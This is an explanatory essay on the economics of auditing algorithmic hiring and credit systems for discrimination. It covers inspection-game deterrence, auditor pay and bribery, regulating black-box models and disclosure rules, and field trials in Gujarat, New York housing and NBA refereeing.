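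The threshold makes small budgets ineffective. Das and colleagues prove that below a certain budget, universal misreporting is an equilibrium under every audit strategy within that budget. In the deployer game, an auditor facing 1,000 similar employers needs just over 200 audits to deter them all. If it has 150 and spreads them evenly, each employer gains 10 from discriminating and expects to pay 7.5 in fines, so all of them discriminate and the auditor reports 150 findings without preventing any discrimination.

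The auditor could deter more employers by announcing that it will draw all 150 audits from a published list of 700. That raises the audit rate on the list to 0.21, enough to deter those 700, though the other 300 would know they would not be audited. The threshold is also less sharp if some employers gain more from discriminating than others, since a rate of 0.15 deters any employer that gains less than 7.5.

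If the auditor commits to an audit rate, the size of the fine matters again. Das and colleagues show that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit can help such an auditor but never hurt it, because when the penalty rises, the auditor can cut its audit rate proportionally without changing anyone's behaviour. With a fine of 100, the auditor needs just over 100 audits to deter all 1,000 employers, so its budget of 150 is enough.

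### Audits that make mistakes

Real audits miss some discrimination and flag some deployers that have done nothing wrong. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) allows for the first error by giving each inspection a probability below 1 of catching a violator. Let $t$ be this detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the chance that an audit flags a deployer that complies. A discriminating deployer gains $g$ and expects to pay $ptF$, while a complying one expects to pay $pfF$. Compliance therefore pays only if

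$$p(t-f)F \geq g$$

An audit with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ deters at $p = 0.25$, since $0.25 \times 0.8 \times 50 = 10$. One with $t = 0.6$ and $f = 0.5$ cannot deter at any audit rate, because even if the auditor examines every deployer, discriminating raises the expected fine by only 5, which is less than the gain of 10. With these numbers, $t - f$ must be at least 0.2 for deterrence to be possible. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, also allow for false alarms and conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party complies if the inspector announces its procedure.

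A fine large enough to make up for a bad audit imposes heavy losses on deployers that comply. With a fine of 100 and an audit of every deployer, the second audit would be just enough to deter violations, but half of the complying deployers would be fined. Each would therefore expect to lose 50, compared with 1.25 under the better audit. At the lowest audit rate that deters violations, the expected cost to a complying deployer is $fg/(t-f)$, which does not depend on the size of the fine.

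Simple statistical triggers can work badly when applied to small employers. Suppose an auditor flags any employer where the impact ratio for either sex is below 0.8, and each employer has 20 male and 20 female applicants. An employer that tosses a fair coin for every applicant will be flagged about 46% of the time. One that selects each man with a probability of 50% and each woman with a probability of 30% will be flagged about 79% of the time. Because these rates differ by only 33 percentage points, the auditor has to examine about 60% of employers to deter discrimination. A fair employer then expects to pay about 14 in penalties, which is more than an employer would gain by discriminating. With 200 applicants of each sex, the false-alarm rate would fall to about 3% and the detection rate would rise to about 99%, so auditing 21% of employers would be enough.

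The auditor's pay also affects its error rates. So far, the auditor has earned $B$ only for confirmed findings. If it earned $B$ for every accusation, it would accuse every deployer it audited. Both $t$ and $f$ would be 1, so deployers would pay the same whether or not they discriminated, and no fine could deter them.

One remedy is to charge the auditor a sum $L$ for each accusation that a court rejects. If courts get the facts right, the auditor gains from an accusation only when its confidence exceeds $L/(B+L)$. With $B = 4$, it accuses on the slightest suspicion if $L$ is zero, at above 50% confidence if $L$ is 4, and at above 75% if $L$ is 12. But if $L$ is too high, the auditor doesn't pursue even strong cases, and $t$ falls along with $f$.

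*How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) describes this trade-off in a model of arrests. Stronger penalties for wrongful arrest can reduce false positives but increase crime. When the penalties are too weak, however, officers investigate badly and deterrence falls, so strengthening them reduces both crime and false convictions.

### Auditors who can be bought

An auditor may also find discrimination and keep quiet about it. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) considers a principal, an agent, and a supervisor who watches the agent and learns things the principal cannot see. In an audit, these would be the regulator, the deployer and the auditor. Tirole mostly sets aside how hard the supervisor works and asks whether it will report what it knows. If the principal can see every payment between the supervisor and the agent, it needs to pay the supervisor only a flat fee, because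 the supervisor then has no reason to lie.

If the agent can secretly reward the supervisor, the flat fee makes the supervisor's silence cheap to buy. In Tirole's example, a production engineer samples a worker's output and reports how many pieces are faulty. If the principal rewards good reports, the engineer and the worker both gain by understating the faults and sharing the reward. In this extreme case, the principal learns nothing and would not hire the engineer. Supervision keeps some value if the principal later sees an outcome related to the quality of the work, because the principal can then tie the supervisor's pay to that outcome.

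In the inspection game, a finding is worth 4 to the auditor and costs the deployer 50, so both gain if the deployer secretly pays the auditor any amount in between to suppress it. To rule out every such deal, the regulator would have to raise the auditor's bounty to 50, the full fine. Tirole points out that hidden rewards are mostly not in cash, because cash could serve as evidence of collusion. Defence contractors, for instance, give jobs to civil servants they have dealt with. Such favours may be worth less to the recipient than they cost to provide. If the best favour a deployer would give to avoid the fine is worth only 15 to the auditor, a bounty of 15 is enough.

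An auditor that opposes the deployer out of conviction is harder to bribe. A civil rights group that values exposing an offender at 60 would reject anything the deployer was willing to offer, even if the regulator paid no bounty. This is perhaps the best argument for an adversarial auditor when the regulator cannot see dealings between the auditor and the deployer.

Tirole recommends keeping relationships between supervisors and agents short, rotating supervisors, and using independent auditors or consultants. A supervisor and an agent who deal with each other for years can trust each other to return favours, and the agent is better placed than the principal to know whether the supervisor has kept its side of a bargain. A firm that audits the same employer every year is in this position. But Tirole notes that consultants are expensive and often have limited access to information, so a regulator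 may have to choose between an auditor that knows the system well and one that has no ties to its owner.

Tirole also expects organisations to rely on impersonal rules, which leave a supervisor little discretion to trade for favours. The four-fifths rule could be one such rule, but it would wrongly flag almost half of the small employers in the earlier example that treat men and women alike.

### When officials should be biased

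Conviction can also make an auditor work harder. In *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, Prendergast (2007) studies officials who work because they care about what they do, and concludes that they should be biased, some more sympathetic than their employer to the people they deal with and others more hostile.

*The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004), an earlier draft, explains how this works. An employer cannot observe how much effort an official puts into reaching an accurate decision, so the official works harder if he likes how accuracy affects the people concerned. A patient wants heart surgery only if he needs it, so accurate diagnosis is good for patients, and a doctor who cares about them will work harder at it. Tax cheats want to escape investigation at least as much as honest taxpayers do. If they want it more, accuracy is on average bad for the people the tax office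 might investigate, and the official with the best reason to be thorough is one who dislikes them.

Deployers are more like taxpayers than patients, because a more accurate examination can leave them worse off as a group. Suppose one employer complies and another discriminates. A finding costs the compliant employer 50 in fines and the discriminating one 60, because the latter also loses its gain of 10. A careless auditor judges each employer correctly 60% of the time, and a careful one 90% of the time. The extra care saves the compliant employer 15 on average and costs the discriminating one 18. Together they lose 3, so an auditor who sympathised with employers in general would prefer to be careless, and a hostile one would prefer to be careful.

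Appeals strengthen the case for a hostile auditor. An employer will appeal against a mistaken finding but never against a mistaken clearance. If appeals overturn half the mistaken findings, the auditor's extra care is worth only 7.5 to the employer that complies. Applicants could in principle complain about mistaken clearances, but most, like Mobley, see only a rejection.

The 2004 draft assumes that the employer sees whatever evidence the official collects, so the official cannot lie. A hostile official in this model therefore works harder but makes no false accusations. A hostile auditor that could slant its evidence might increase $f$ as well as $t$, which would weaken deterrence if $f$ rose more than $t$.

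Recruiting suitable auditors may also be hard. If the employer cannot observe applicants' biases and those biases vary enough, the draft predicts that the job will attract both the officials the employer most wants and those it least wants, because both groups care strongly about influencing decisions. A regulator hiring auditors of recruitment software could end up with both the industry's fiercest critics and its most loyal defenders. Higher pay does not necessarily help, because it also attracts people who care only about the money.

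### Opposing the deployer and serving applicants

An auditor can oppose a deployer without wanting what applicants want. In the game, an auditor that opposes the deployer has a large $B$, so it searches harder and resists bribes. But only a large $h$, the harm it feels when a deployer discriminates, gives it a reason to prefer that deployers not discriminate. The bounty hunter that announces an audit rate just below 0.2 collects 50 from almost one deployer in five, while every deployer keeps discriminating.

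A bounty also affects which deployers the auditor examines. Suppose a small firm openly refuses to hire anyone over 60 and turns away ten people a year, while a large one uses a proxy for age and turns away a thousand. If the first case costs 1 to prove and the second costs 6, an auditor that earns 4 per finding will pursue only the first. The regulator could pay according to the number of people harmed, but the auditor would then have a reason to exaggerate that number.

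After a finding, the employer chooses how to avoid another. It may raise its impact ratio without hiring more people from the disadvantaged group, or abandon its software and go back to human recruiters, whose decisions are harder to test. An auditor that wanted the employer fined or the software withdrawn might be satisfied with either response, even if neither helped the applicants.

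## What theory says about auditing a model the auditor cannot fully see

The inspection game takes an audit's detection and false-alarm rates as given. In practice, they depend on how much of the deployer's model the auditor can examine. A credit-scoring model may combine hundreds of facts about a borrower in ways nobody can follow by reading it, and the lender may refuse to hand it over. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) work out what a regulator should do when it can see only a short description of such a model.

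### Describing the conflict instead of the model

In their theory, the lender wants a score $f(x)$ that predicts as accurately as possible whether a borrower with features $x$ will repay. The regulator also values accuracy, but dislikes a gap between the average scores of majority and minority borrowers:

$$U_{\text{regulator}} = -E[(y-f(x))^2] - \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{majority}} - \bar f_{\text{minority}})$$

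Here $y$ is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the weight the regulator puts on the gap. For the lender, $\lambda$ is zero.

The regulator sees how the score varies, on average, with a few variables. It can dictate those averages, for instance by limiting how much a past default may lower the score. The lender complies and otherwise chooses the model that predicts best. The regulator therefore has to decide which variables the averages should cover.

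Suppose a lender scores borrowers out of 100, taking off 30 points for a past default and 10 for a short credit history. Minority and majority borrowers default at the same rate, 20%, but 60% of minority borrowers have a short history, compared with 20% of majority borrowers. Minority borrowers therefore score 4 points lower on average. If the groups are equally large and defaults are unrelated to the length of credit history, defaults account for 86% of the variation in scores, so a description meant to capture as much of the model as possible would cover defaults. But changing the default penalty would leave the gap at 4 points, because defaults are equally common in both groups. A description that covers credit history captures only 14% of the variation, but it lets the regulator shrink the gap by cutting the 10-point penalty, while the lender can still use defaults as it likes.

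Blattner and colleagues call these the agnostic and the targeted description. They show that the regulator's ideal score differs from the lender's by an amount that depends only on how likely the borrower is to belong to the majority:

$$f_{\text{regulator}}(x) = f_{\text{lender}}(x) - c\,(g(x)-\bar g)$$

In this formula, $g(x)$ is the share of majority members among borrowers with features $x$, $\bar g$ is their share among all borrowers, and $c$ rises with $\lambda$. The best description therefore uses the variables that best predict group membership, even if they do little to predict repayment. The regulator needs data on race to choose these variables, but the lender does not need to know anyone's race.

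This gives an adversarial auditor an advantage even if it works no harder than an auditor that only wants to explain the model. The adversarial auditor cares about the gap, so it has a reason to look at credit history, while the other auditor will look at defaults.

The regulator could instead ban complex models and allow only scores simple enough to read in full. Blattner and colleagues prove that this is better for the regulator only if a few variables can describe its ideal score more fully than they can describe its disagreement with the lender. Otherwise, the ban loses a lot of information to resolve a small disagreement.

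### The test on credit-bureau files

They tried these policies on the files of about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 variables for each person. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, trained the models on 80% of the files, and tested them on the rest. The simulated lender approved anyone with a predicted chance of repaying of at least 85%. The descriptions and the simple models each used five variables.

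| Model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Gap in average scores (percentage points) | Variation in repayment explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, unconstrained | 4.5 | 10.1 | 28% |
| Complex, agnostic description | 0.9 | 4.6 | 21% |
| Complex, targeted description | less than 0.1 | 4.0 | 21% |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 6.2 | 15% |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 3.5 | 12% |

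(The last column follows from the prediction errors in the paper.)

The agnostic description mostly covered signs of past credit problems, such as the share of accounts that had ever been overdue. The targeted description added information about how people use credit and how much they can get, such as whether they pay off their balance and their average card limit.

The paper's introduction gives the reduction from a simple model as only 1.0 percentage point, but its detailed results show that the gap falls by 3.5 points, to 1.0 point, when the regulator chooses the simple model. On approvals, a simple model can therefore do about as well as a complex one with an agnostic description. Its main drawback is that it predicts repayment much worse.

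The targeted description also has drawbacks. The constrained model predicts repayment about as well as a single commercial credit score does on the same files, so the lender loses roughly all of its complex model's advantage over that score. The average scores of the two groups still differ by 4.0 points. Approval rates are nearly equal at the 85% cutoff but might not be at another, and the remaining gap would matter if the lender used scores to set interest rates.

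The lender was simulated and had no preference for discrimination built in. Its goals conflicted with the regulator's only because it was set to maximize accuracy alone. A prejudiced lender might use the part of the model that the description leaves out quite differently.

### What a regulator should require deployers to disclose

*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) deals with prejudiced deployers. Some employers in its model are prejudiced, as in Becker's theory of discrimination, and others care only about productivity. The regulator cannot tell them apart and does not know which characteristics predict productivity. It can only decide which characteristics employers may use.

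Without algorithms, the regulator faces a trade-off. Each characteristic it lets employers consider may help honest ones choose better, but may also give prejudiced ones a proxy for the group they dislike. Under fairly general conditions, some discrimination remains even with the best rules.

Algorithms can remove the trade-off if employers must disclose the training data, the training procedure and the rule that turns predictions into decisions. For example, two call centres might both mark down applicants who live more than ten miles away. At the first, the data show that distant workers leave sooner. At the second, distance has nothing to do with performance, but most distant applicants are Black and the manager does not want to hire them. The decision rules are identical, so a regulator that sees only the rules must allow both or forbid both. A regulator that also has the data and can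 repeat the training will find that distance matters only at the first centre, and can forbid its use at the second.

Kleinberg and colleagues had already argued that the law should make deployers keep these materials. Rambachan and colleagues show formally that, with full disclosure, the regulator should allow every characteristic that predicts the outcome and ban the use of group membership, which reduces discrimination to zero. If employers disclose only the decision rule, the regulator is no better off than it was with human recruiters.

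The result of zero depends on an assumption about who has which characteristics. Suppose a prejudiced employer counts the output of a disliked group at half its value but cannot see who belongs to it. Three kinds of applicant have expected outputs of 10, 8 and 6, and the disliked group makes up 20%, 40% and 60% of them, respectively. The employer values them at 9, 6.4 and 4.2, so it ranks them just as an unprejudiced employer would. If the disliked group instead made up 80% of the best applicants and 20% of the next best, the employer would value them at 6 and 7.2 and rank the next best first. Rambachan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that characteristics linked to lower productivity are always more common in the disadvantaged group.

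They also assume that everyone agrees on the outcome to predict. They cite a health-care algorithm that produced large racial disparities because it predicted the cost of treating patients rather than how ill they were. Full disclosure would reveal that choice to a regulator, but the theory does not specify which outcome the regulator should require. It also does not address small or unrepresentative training data, from which neither side could learn what really predicts performance.

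### Regulating a model's estimates

Rambachan and colleagues assume that people with the same relevant characteristics perform equally well regardless of group. *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu, 2025) drops that assumption. It starts from a 1993 model by Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury in which people decide whether to invest in becoming qualified. If employers expect few women to be qualified, they demand stronger evidence from women. Fewer women then find it worthwhile to qualify, which confirms the expectation, even though the two groups started out identical.

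Requiring equal acceptance rates does not reliably break this cycle. An employer could comply by setting such a low standard for women that becoming qualified barely improves their chances, so women would still have little reason to become qualified.

Zhu's proposal relies on a regulator being able to inspect a model's estimates, which it cannot do with a recruiter's beliefs. The model estimates each applicant's chance of being qualified twice, once as if the applicant were a man and once as if the applicant were a woman. The employer averages the two estimates with fixed weights and must accept everyone whose average is above a single cutoff. Zhu calls this "common identity". Men and women with the same record get the same score, and Zhu proves that self-fulfilling discrimination cannot persist.

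Simply hiding sex from the model does not work if other features reveal it. Consider two records:

| | Estimate if a man | Estimate if a woman | Men among people with this record | Score when sex is hidden | Score under common identity, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 90% | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Record B | 0.76 | 0.57 | 10% | 0.59 | 0.67 |

For both men and women, record B is stronger evidence of being qualified than record A. A model that cannot see sex still ranks record A higher, because most people with record A are men. Fixed weights remove that effect.

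The employer must therefore collect data on sex and use it to train the model, which many deployers try to avoid. The employer must also follow the model's score, because a recruiter who is free to overrule it could bring back the double standard, and the regulator could not inspect the recruiter's own estimate.

### When only the employer can judge applicants

Some judgments, such as how well a candidate would fit a particular team, never enter a dataset. *A Delegation Approach to Regulating Hiring Discrimination* (Martellini and Menzio, 2023) studies a labour authority that sees whom a prejudiced firm hires but not how good the applicants were. The authority has no algorithm to inspect and cannot impose fines. It can only give the firm more or less freedom over its future hiring.

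Suppose the quality of applicants from the disliked group is spread evenly between −10 and 10, a worker at zero is just worth hiring, and the firm's distaste for the group is 6. An unprejudiced firm would hire half of these applicants, but without intervention this firm hires only those above 6, or 20%. The authority can promise the firm more freedom later if it hires now and less if it does not. If that difference is worth 4 to the firm, it will hire anyone above 2, or 40% of applicants.

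The authority's harshest punishment is to take over hiring permanently and accept every applicant from the group, whatever their quality. Its average gain per applicant is then zero, compared with 1.6 if it had left the prejudiced firm alone and 2.5 if the firm had no prejudice. The threat of a takeover is useful because it makes the firm hire more fairly in the meantime. Yet Martellini and Menzio show that under the best scheme the authority is certain to take over eventually. It cannot tell a firm that keeps rejecting good applicants from one that has had a run of weak ones, so it has to punish both.

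They show that when quality is spread evenly like this, the authority gains from such a scheme whenever the distaste exceeds half the top quality (here, 5). The authority may do better to leave a mildly prejudiced firm alone, because the benefit of the firm's knowledge of applicants outweighs the harm from its bias.

### Where the four theories part

| | What the deployer wants | What the regulator sees | What the regulator controls |
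|---|---|---|---|
| Blattner and colleagues | Accurate predictions | A summary of the model in a few variables | The figures in the summary |
| Rambachan and colleagues | Productive workers, but some employers dislike a group | Data, training procedure and decision rule | Which characteristics employers may use |
| Zhu | Qualified applicants | The model's estimates and how it was trained | How estimates become decisions |
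| Martellini and Menzio | Good workers, but not from one group | Whom the firm hires | The firm's future freedom |

These differences affect the advice. Rambachan and colleagues include a ban on using group membership in their remedy because, in their theory, people with the same relevant characteristics perform alike. In Zhu's setting, a model under such a ban can still infer sex from other features. An auditor would have to find out which theory fits the labour market in question before recommending either remedy, but the two groups' records may look similar in both cases.

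All four also assume a well-intentioned regulator that needs no payment to audit, unlike the auditors in the inspection game, who weigh each audit against its cost. The results therefore show what an auditor could achieve with a given level of access to the model, but not whether anyone would have a reason to use that access.

### The audited model must be the model in use

A description, disclosure or set of estimates is useful only if it describes the model that makes the decisions. The audited model may differ from that one because the vendor retrains its software every month, or because each employer switches on different features or sets a different cutoff. Workday says that its customers configure the features in dispute in *Mobley*, so an audit of the vendor's standard version might not describe what any one employer uses. A lawsuit also concerns past decisions, and the version that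 made them may no longer exist unless someone was required to keep it.

Penalties are less effective when the audited model differs from the one in use. In the earlier example, an audit that caught 90% of discriminating deployers and wrongly flagged 10% of the others had to reach a quarter of deployers to deter discrimination. Suppose the audited model is the one in use only 60% of the time, and the rest of the time the audit flags 10% of deployers whether or not they discriminate. The detection rate then falls to 58%, and the auditor has to examine about 42% of deployers to deter discrimination.

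In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) call for continuous or adaptive auditing because a model can change after an audit ends.

### What helps an auditor

No finite set of queries can certify that a model is fair in every case it will handle. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated four audits, and in three of them some unfairness stayed undetectable even with 5,000 queries.

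An auditor can learn more from its queries if it already has records of real cases with known correct answers. It can then check the model's answers for accuracy as well as for a gap between groups. If the answers are much less accurate than a competent model's would be, they probably did not come from the model in use. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also prove that the auditor must keep these records private, because a public dataset offers no protection against substituted answers.

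In the simulations, the method worked best on an easy task, telling whether people in photographs were smiling. Competent models make similar numbers of mistakes on this task, so an unusual number stands out. The method worked less well when the task was to predict from census data whether someone had a job. Repayment is also hard to predict, and the best model in the credit-bureau test explained only 28% of the variation. Prior data will therefore probably be of limited help in auditing lenders.

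An auditor can check one source of data against another. *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) considers a regulator that can use both an official data channel and what ordinary users see. In one simulation, a video platform reports each creator's popularity and earnings through the official channel, while its public pages show each video's views and how much it earns per view. The regulator can add up the public figures and compare them with the official ones.

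How much this helps depends on how reliably the regulator can link the two sources. With a perfect link, the regulator can verify every official figure, but it could also have done the whole audit from the public pages. If the link is no better than a guess, the regulator has to trust the official figures. Most real cases are probably in between. In hiring, the link may be weak, since an applicant like Mobley sees only a rejection.

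The deployer holds the best data on who applies, so an outside auditor may have to guess. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model's true gap between men and women was 0.01, but when they tested it on people from other states, their estimates of the gap were off by about 0.13 on average. Data from some states would have led an auditor to the wrong conclusion.

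Their solution is an agreement under which the auditor names the protected trait and the number of records it wants. The deployer runs its model on its own data, protects people's privacy by adding noise or creating artificial records with the same patterns, and hands over the result. The auditor can correct for the noise because it knows how much there is. Suppose the deployer keeps each yes-or-no entry with a probability of 75% and reverses it otherwise, and the auditor sees approvals in 40% of the records. If the true rate is $r$, then

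$$0.75r + 0.25(1-r) = 0.40$$

so $r$ is 30%. The price of privacy is a larger sample: the auditor needs more than four times as many records for the same precision.

Terms agreed in advance could also prevent disputes over missing data, such as the applicants' ages in *Mobley*. Using the deployer's data solves the problem of testing on the wrong people. But because the auditor in this scheme never queries the model itself, it still needs its own records or a second source to check that the results come from the right model.

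### Whom secrecy serves

Deployers often say that they cannot disclose more because applicants would game the system. The legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that harmful gaming is possible in fewer situations than deployers claim, and that secrecy often protects the deployer's interests more than the public's.

In their analysis, the danger depends on how closely a feature is tied to the quality the deployer cares about, how easily people can change it, and whether the change leads to a wrong decision. A borrower who starts paying on time because she learns that late payments lower her score becomes a better risk, so the lender loses nothing. An applicant cannot change the year she finished school, so she cannot game that feature. Adding a fashionable keyword to a résumé is easy and is weak evidence of ability,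 so disclosing that the keyword counts could do harm, though it would also show that the employer relies on a poor measure.

The gaming argument is weaker still against an auditor, since a deployer can show its model to a regulator or a court's expert without publishing it to applicants. Disclosure to competitors is a more serious worry for a vendor that sells the model. Cryptography can partly address this worry. *FairZK* (2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a deployer prove that its model reaches a certain fairness score without revealing the model. The regulator would still need assurance that the same model makes the decisions.

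Such a proof also discloses less than Rambachan and colleagues call for. The second call centre might be able to prove that its scores meet a fairness target, but the proof would not show the regulator that distance is unrelated to how well people do the job.

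## Field experiments on auditors' pay and on monitoring discrimination

Researchers have tested some of the theory's conditions on pollution auditors in India, landlords in New York and basketball referees. None of these studies involved an algorithm, and the Indian one did not concern discrimination. They are still relevant because people audit algorithms and decide what to do about the results.

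### Who paid the auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must file a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, much as employers in New York do for audits of their hiring software. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial, run with the state's pollution regulator, in which some factories neither chose nor paid their auditors.

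The sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for these audits. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010.

| | Old system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | About $480 | $900 |
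| Checks on the auditor's readings | None that affected pay | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20%, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In 2010, fees ranged from $700 to $1,050 |

The old fee was too low to pay for an honest audit, which cost about $800 at a textile plant, the most common type. Some auditors had therefore probably been making up their readings. To check, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system late in the second year, without warning the auditors.

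For fine particles in boiler smoke, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. The new system cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%.

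In the inspection game, this would be a large rise in the detection rate. If auditors never invented a violation, then by these figures they reported about 35% of the readings over the limit under the old system and about 86% under the new one.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading complied when the plant was under the new system, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest firms.

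Gujarat already had some of the safeguards Tirole recommended. No firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. These rules did not keep auditors honest while the plants chose and paid them.

The trial introduced all its changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, a higher fee would do little without the repeat readings, because a plant could still secretly pay the auditor. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, since reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of 2010, just when the bonus began. But the bonus began at the same time for everyone, so something else could have caused the jump.

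### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. Water pollutants were 0.30 standard deviations lower, while air pollutants showed no clear change. A few very dirty plants in the old-system group account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the very high readings were genuine.

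The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases when the plant was over the limit but below 1.5 times the limit, compared with more than 70% when it was above ten times the limit.

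This fits the inspection game, in which a higher detection rate deters only those who face a large enough penalty. Honest audits of hiring software might also change only the worst cases, or none at all if nobody penalises what the auditors find.

### Neutral auditors and adversarial ones

The new system's bonus rewarded auditors for agreeing with the colleges' readings, whether a plant had passed or failed, so they gained nothing by finding a violation. The reform made auditors who had depended on the plants roughly neutral, but it did not make them adversarial.

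The trial is therefore good evidence for independent pay combined with checks on the auditor's work. It provides no evidence on whether auditors would do even better if their objectives opposed the plants'. A bounty for each violation might have made the same auditors search harder or exaggerate.

A similar reform for algorithms would need a way to check the auditors. In Gujarat, a college could return to the same chimney, usually within a couple of weeks, and measure the same pollutant against a legal limit. A second auditor of a hiring model would need the version the first auditor examined, the same applicants' records and an agreed measure of discrimination. If the law made deployers keep the model and the records, the check could be more exact than it was in Gujarat, because a stored model doesn't change from week to week as emissions do.

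Someone would also have to assign the auditors and fund the pool, as the researchers did in the trial. The regulator would have to be willing to punish. Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities to about one in ten of the sampled plants in the year before the trial.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, cite the Gujarat trial as evidence that an auditor's independence matters. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in auditing the most advanced AI models where the potential harm is severe, the information is sensitive and a developer's claims are expensive to verify. Elsewhere, private auditors under public oversight may be more efficient. Their advice rests on case studies of nine industries, but they did not measure how well the audits worked. Hiring and lending software also has many more deployers than the most advanced AI models. By their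 reasoning, this favours private auditors, although the sensitivity of applicants' records favours public ones.

### Phone calls to New York landlords

The Gujarat trial improved existing audits. *Can the Government Deter Discrimination?* (Fang, Guess and Humphreys 2019) reports a trial in New York that tested whether telling landlords that the city government was monitoring them was enough to reduce discrimination. The researchers designed the trial with the city, whose Commission on Human Rights enforces the local anti-discrimination law.

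Between April 2012 and December 2013, the researchers sampled flats advertised on the classified ads website Craigslist. Three testers of the same sex, one white, one Black and one Hispanic, pursued each flat, with fictitious but equivalent incomes, occupations and credit scores. If all three got an appointment to see the flat, the landlord or broker entered the experiment. The testers pursued 2,711 advertisements, of which 653 met this condition. About 85% of the participants were brokers.

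About two hours before the first viewing, a city employee phoned a random selection of these landlords. In one version, the employee described a campaign to "remind landlords and brokers of their obligations under fair housing law". In the other, the employee added that discrimination was illegal and could lead to civil penalties of up to $250,000. A control group got no call. The testers, who did not know which landlords the city had phoned, recorded whether each landlord called them back after the viewing and whether they received an offer.

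The table shows how many percentage points Hispanic and Black testers fell behind white testers, and how each call changed that gap. The p-values in brackets are the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real difference.

| | Gap without a call | Change after the reminder | Change after the warning of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic testers, callbacks | 6.4 (0.014) | −3.7 (0.41) | −6.6 (0.056) |
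| Hispanic testers, offers | 4.9 (0.031) | −1.9 (0.59) | −2.3 (0.52) |
| Black testers, callbacks | 4.6 (0.115) | −0.6 (0.90) | +2.0 (0.68) |
| Black testers, offers | 2.0 (0.42) | −0.4 (0.90) | +1.8 (0.62) |

Landlords who had not been phoned called back 21.3% of white testers and 14.9% of Hispanic testers. The warning of penalties seems to have closed that gap, but only this one of the eight changes came near the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, Fang and colleagues could not rule out that phoning landlords had no effect.

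The trial was too small to reliably detect a change of about 6 points, which was roughly the whole gap, so that result doesn't show the calls were useless. Some landlords who were meant to get a call also hung up or could not be reached in time, which would dilute any effect. In a separate calculation, Fang and colleagues put the probability that the warning reduced callback discrimination against Hispanic testers at about 94%. There is no sign that either call helped Black testers, and the estimates for the warning lean slightly towards more discrimination.

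Andrew Guess suggested to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2018) that the calls may have helped Hispanic applicants more because they faced more discrimination to begin with. This is possible, but the callback gap for Black testers was 4.6 points, which also left room for improvement. The difference between the two groups may also be partly noise. The warning improved callbacks for Hispanic testers relative to Black testers by 8.3 points (p = 0.049) and offers by 4.0 points (p = 0.25).

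In the inspection game, a penalty this large should easily deter discrimination. A landlord who would give up $500 to avoid a Hispanic tenant should change his mind if he sees even a 1-in-500 chance of paying $250,000. Perhaps landlords expected a much smaller fine, or thought that nobody would catch them. The second belief had some basis, because someone who cannot tell that a landlord has discriminated is unlikely to complain. When the testers rated how well landlords had treated them, the ratings showed no discrimination against Hispanic testers, and Black testers reported treatment at least as good as white testers did, though more than a quarter of the ratings were missing.

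The call also reached a person who was about to deal with three applicants and could simply phone one of them back. A similar warning about hiring software would work only if it reached someone who controls the model and gave that person a reason to test it. A large company may well take such a warning more seriously than a broker would, but the New York trial does not show whether it would.

### Referees in the newspapers

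Publicity might change decisions without any formal penalty. In May 2007, the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about a study of referees in the NBA, the main US men's basketball league. The economists Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers had found that players were called for more fouls when the referees were of a different race. They used published game statistics, so this was an outside audit, though their goals did not obviously conflict with the league's.

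In *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, Pope, Price and Wolfers (2014) repeated the test on later seasons. The test measures only whether the difference in fouls between Black and white players changes with the race of the referees, because Black players may commit more or fewer fouls than white players and some referees are stricter than others. In the seasons from 1991 to 2002, a player received 0.18 more fouls per 48 minutes (about 4% of the average) from a crew entirely of the other race than from one entirely of his own. The difference was 0.23 for 2003 to 2006, before the publicity, and almost exactly zero for 2007 to 2010.

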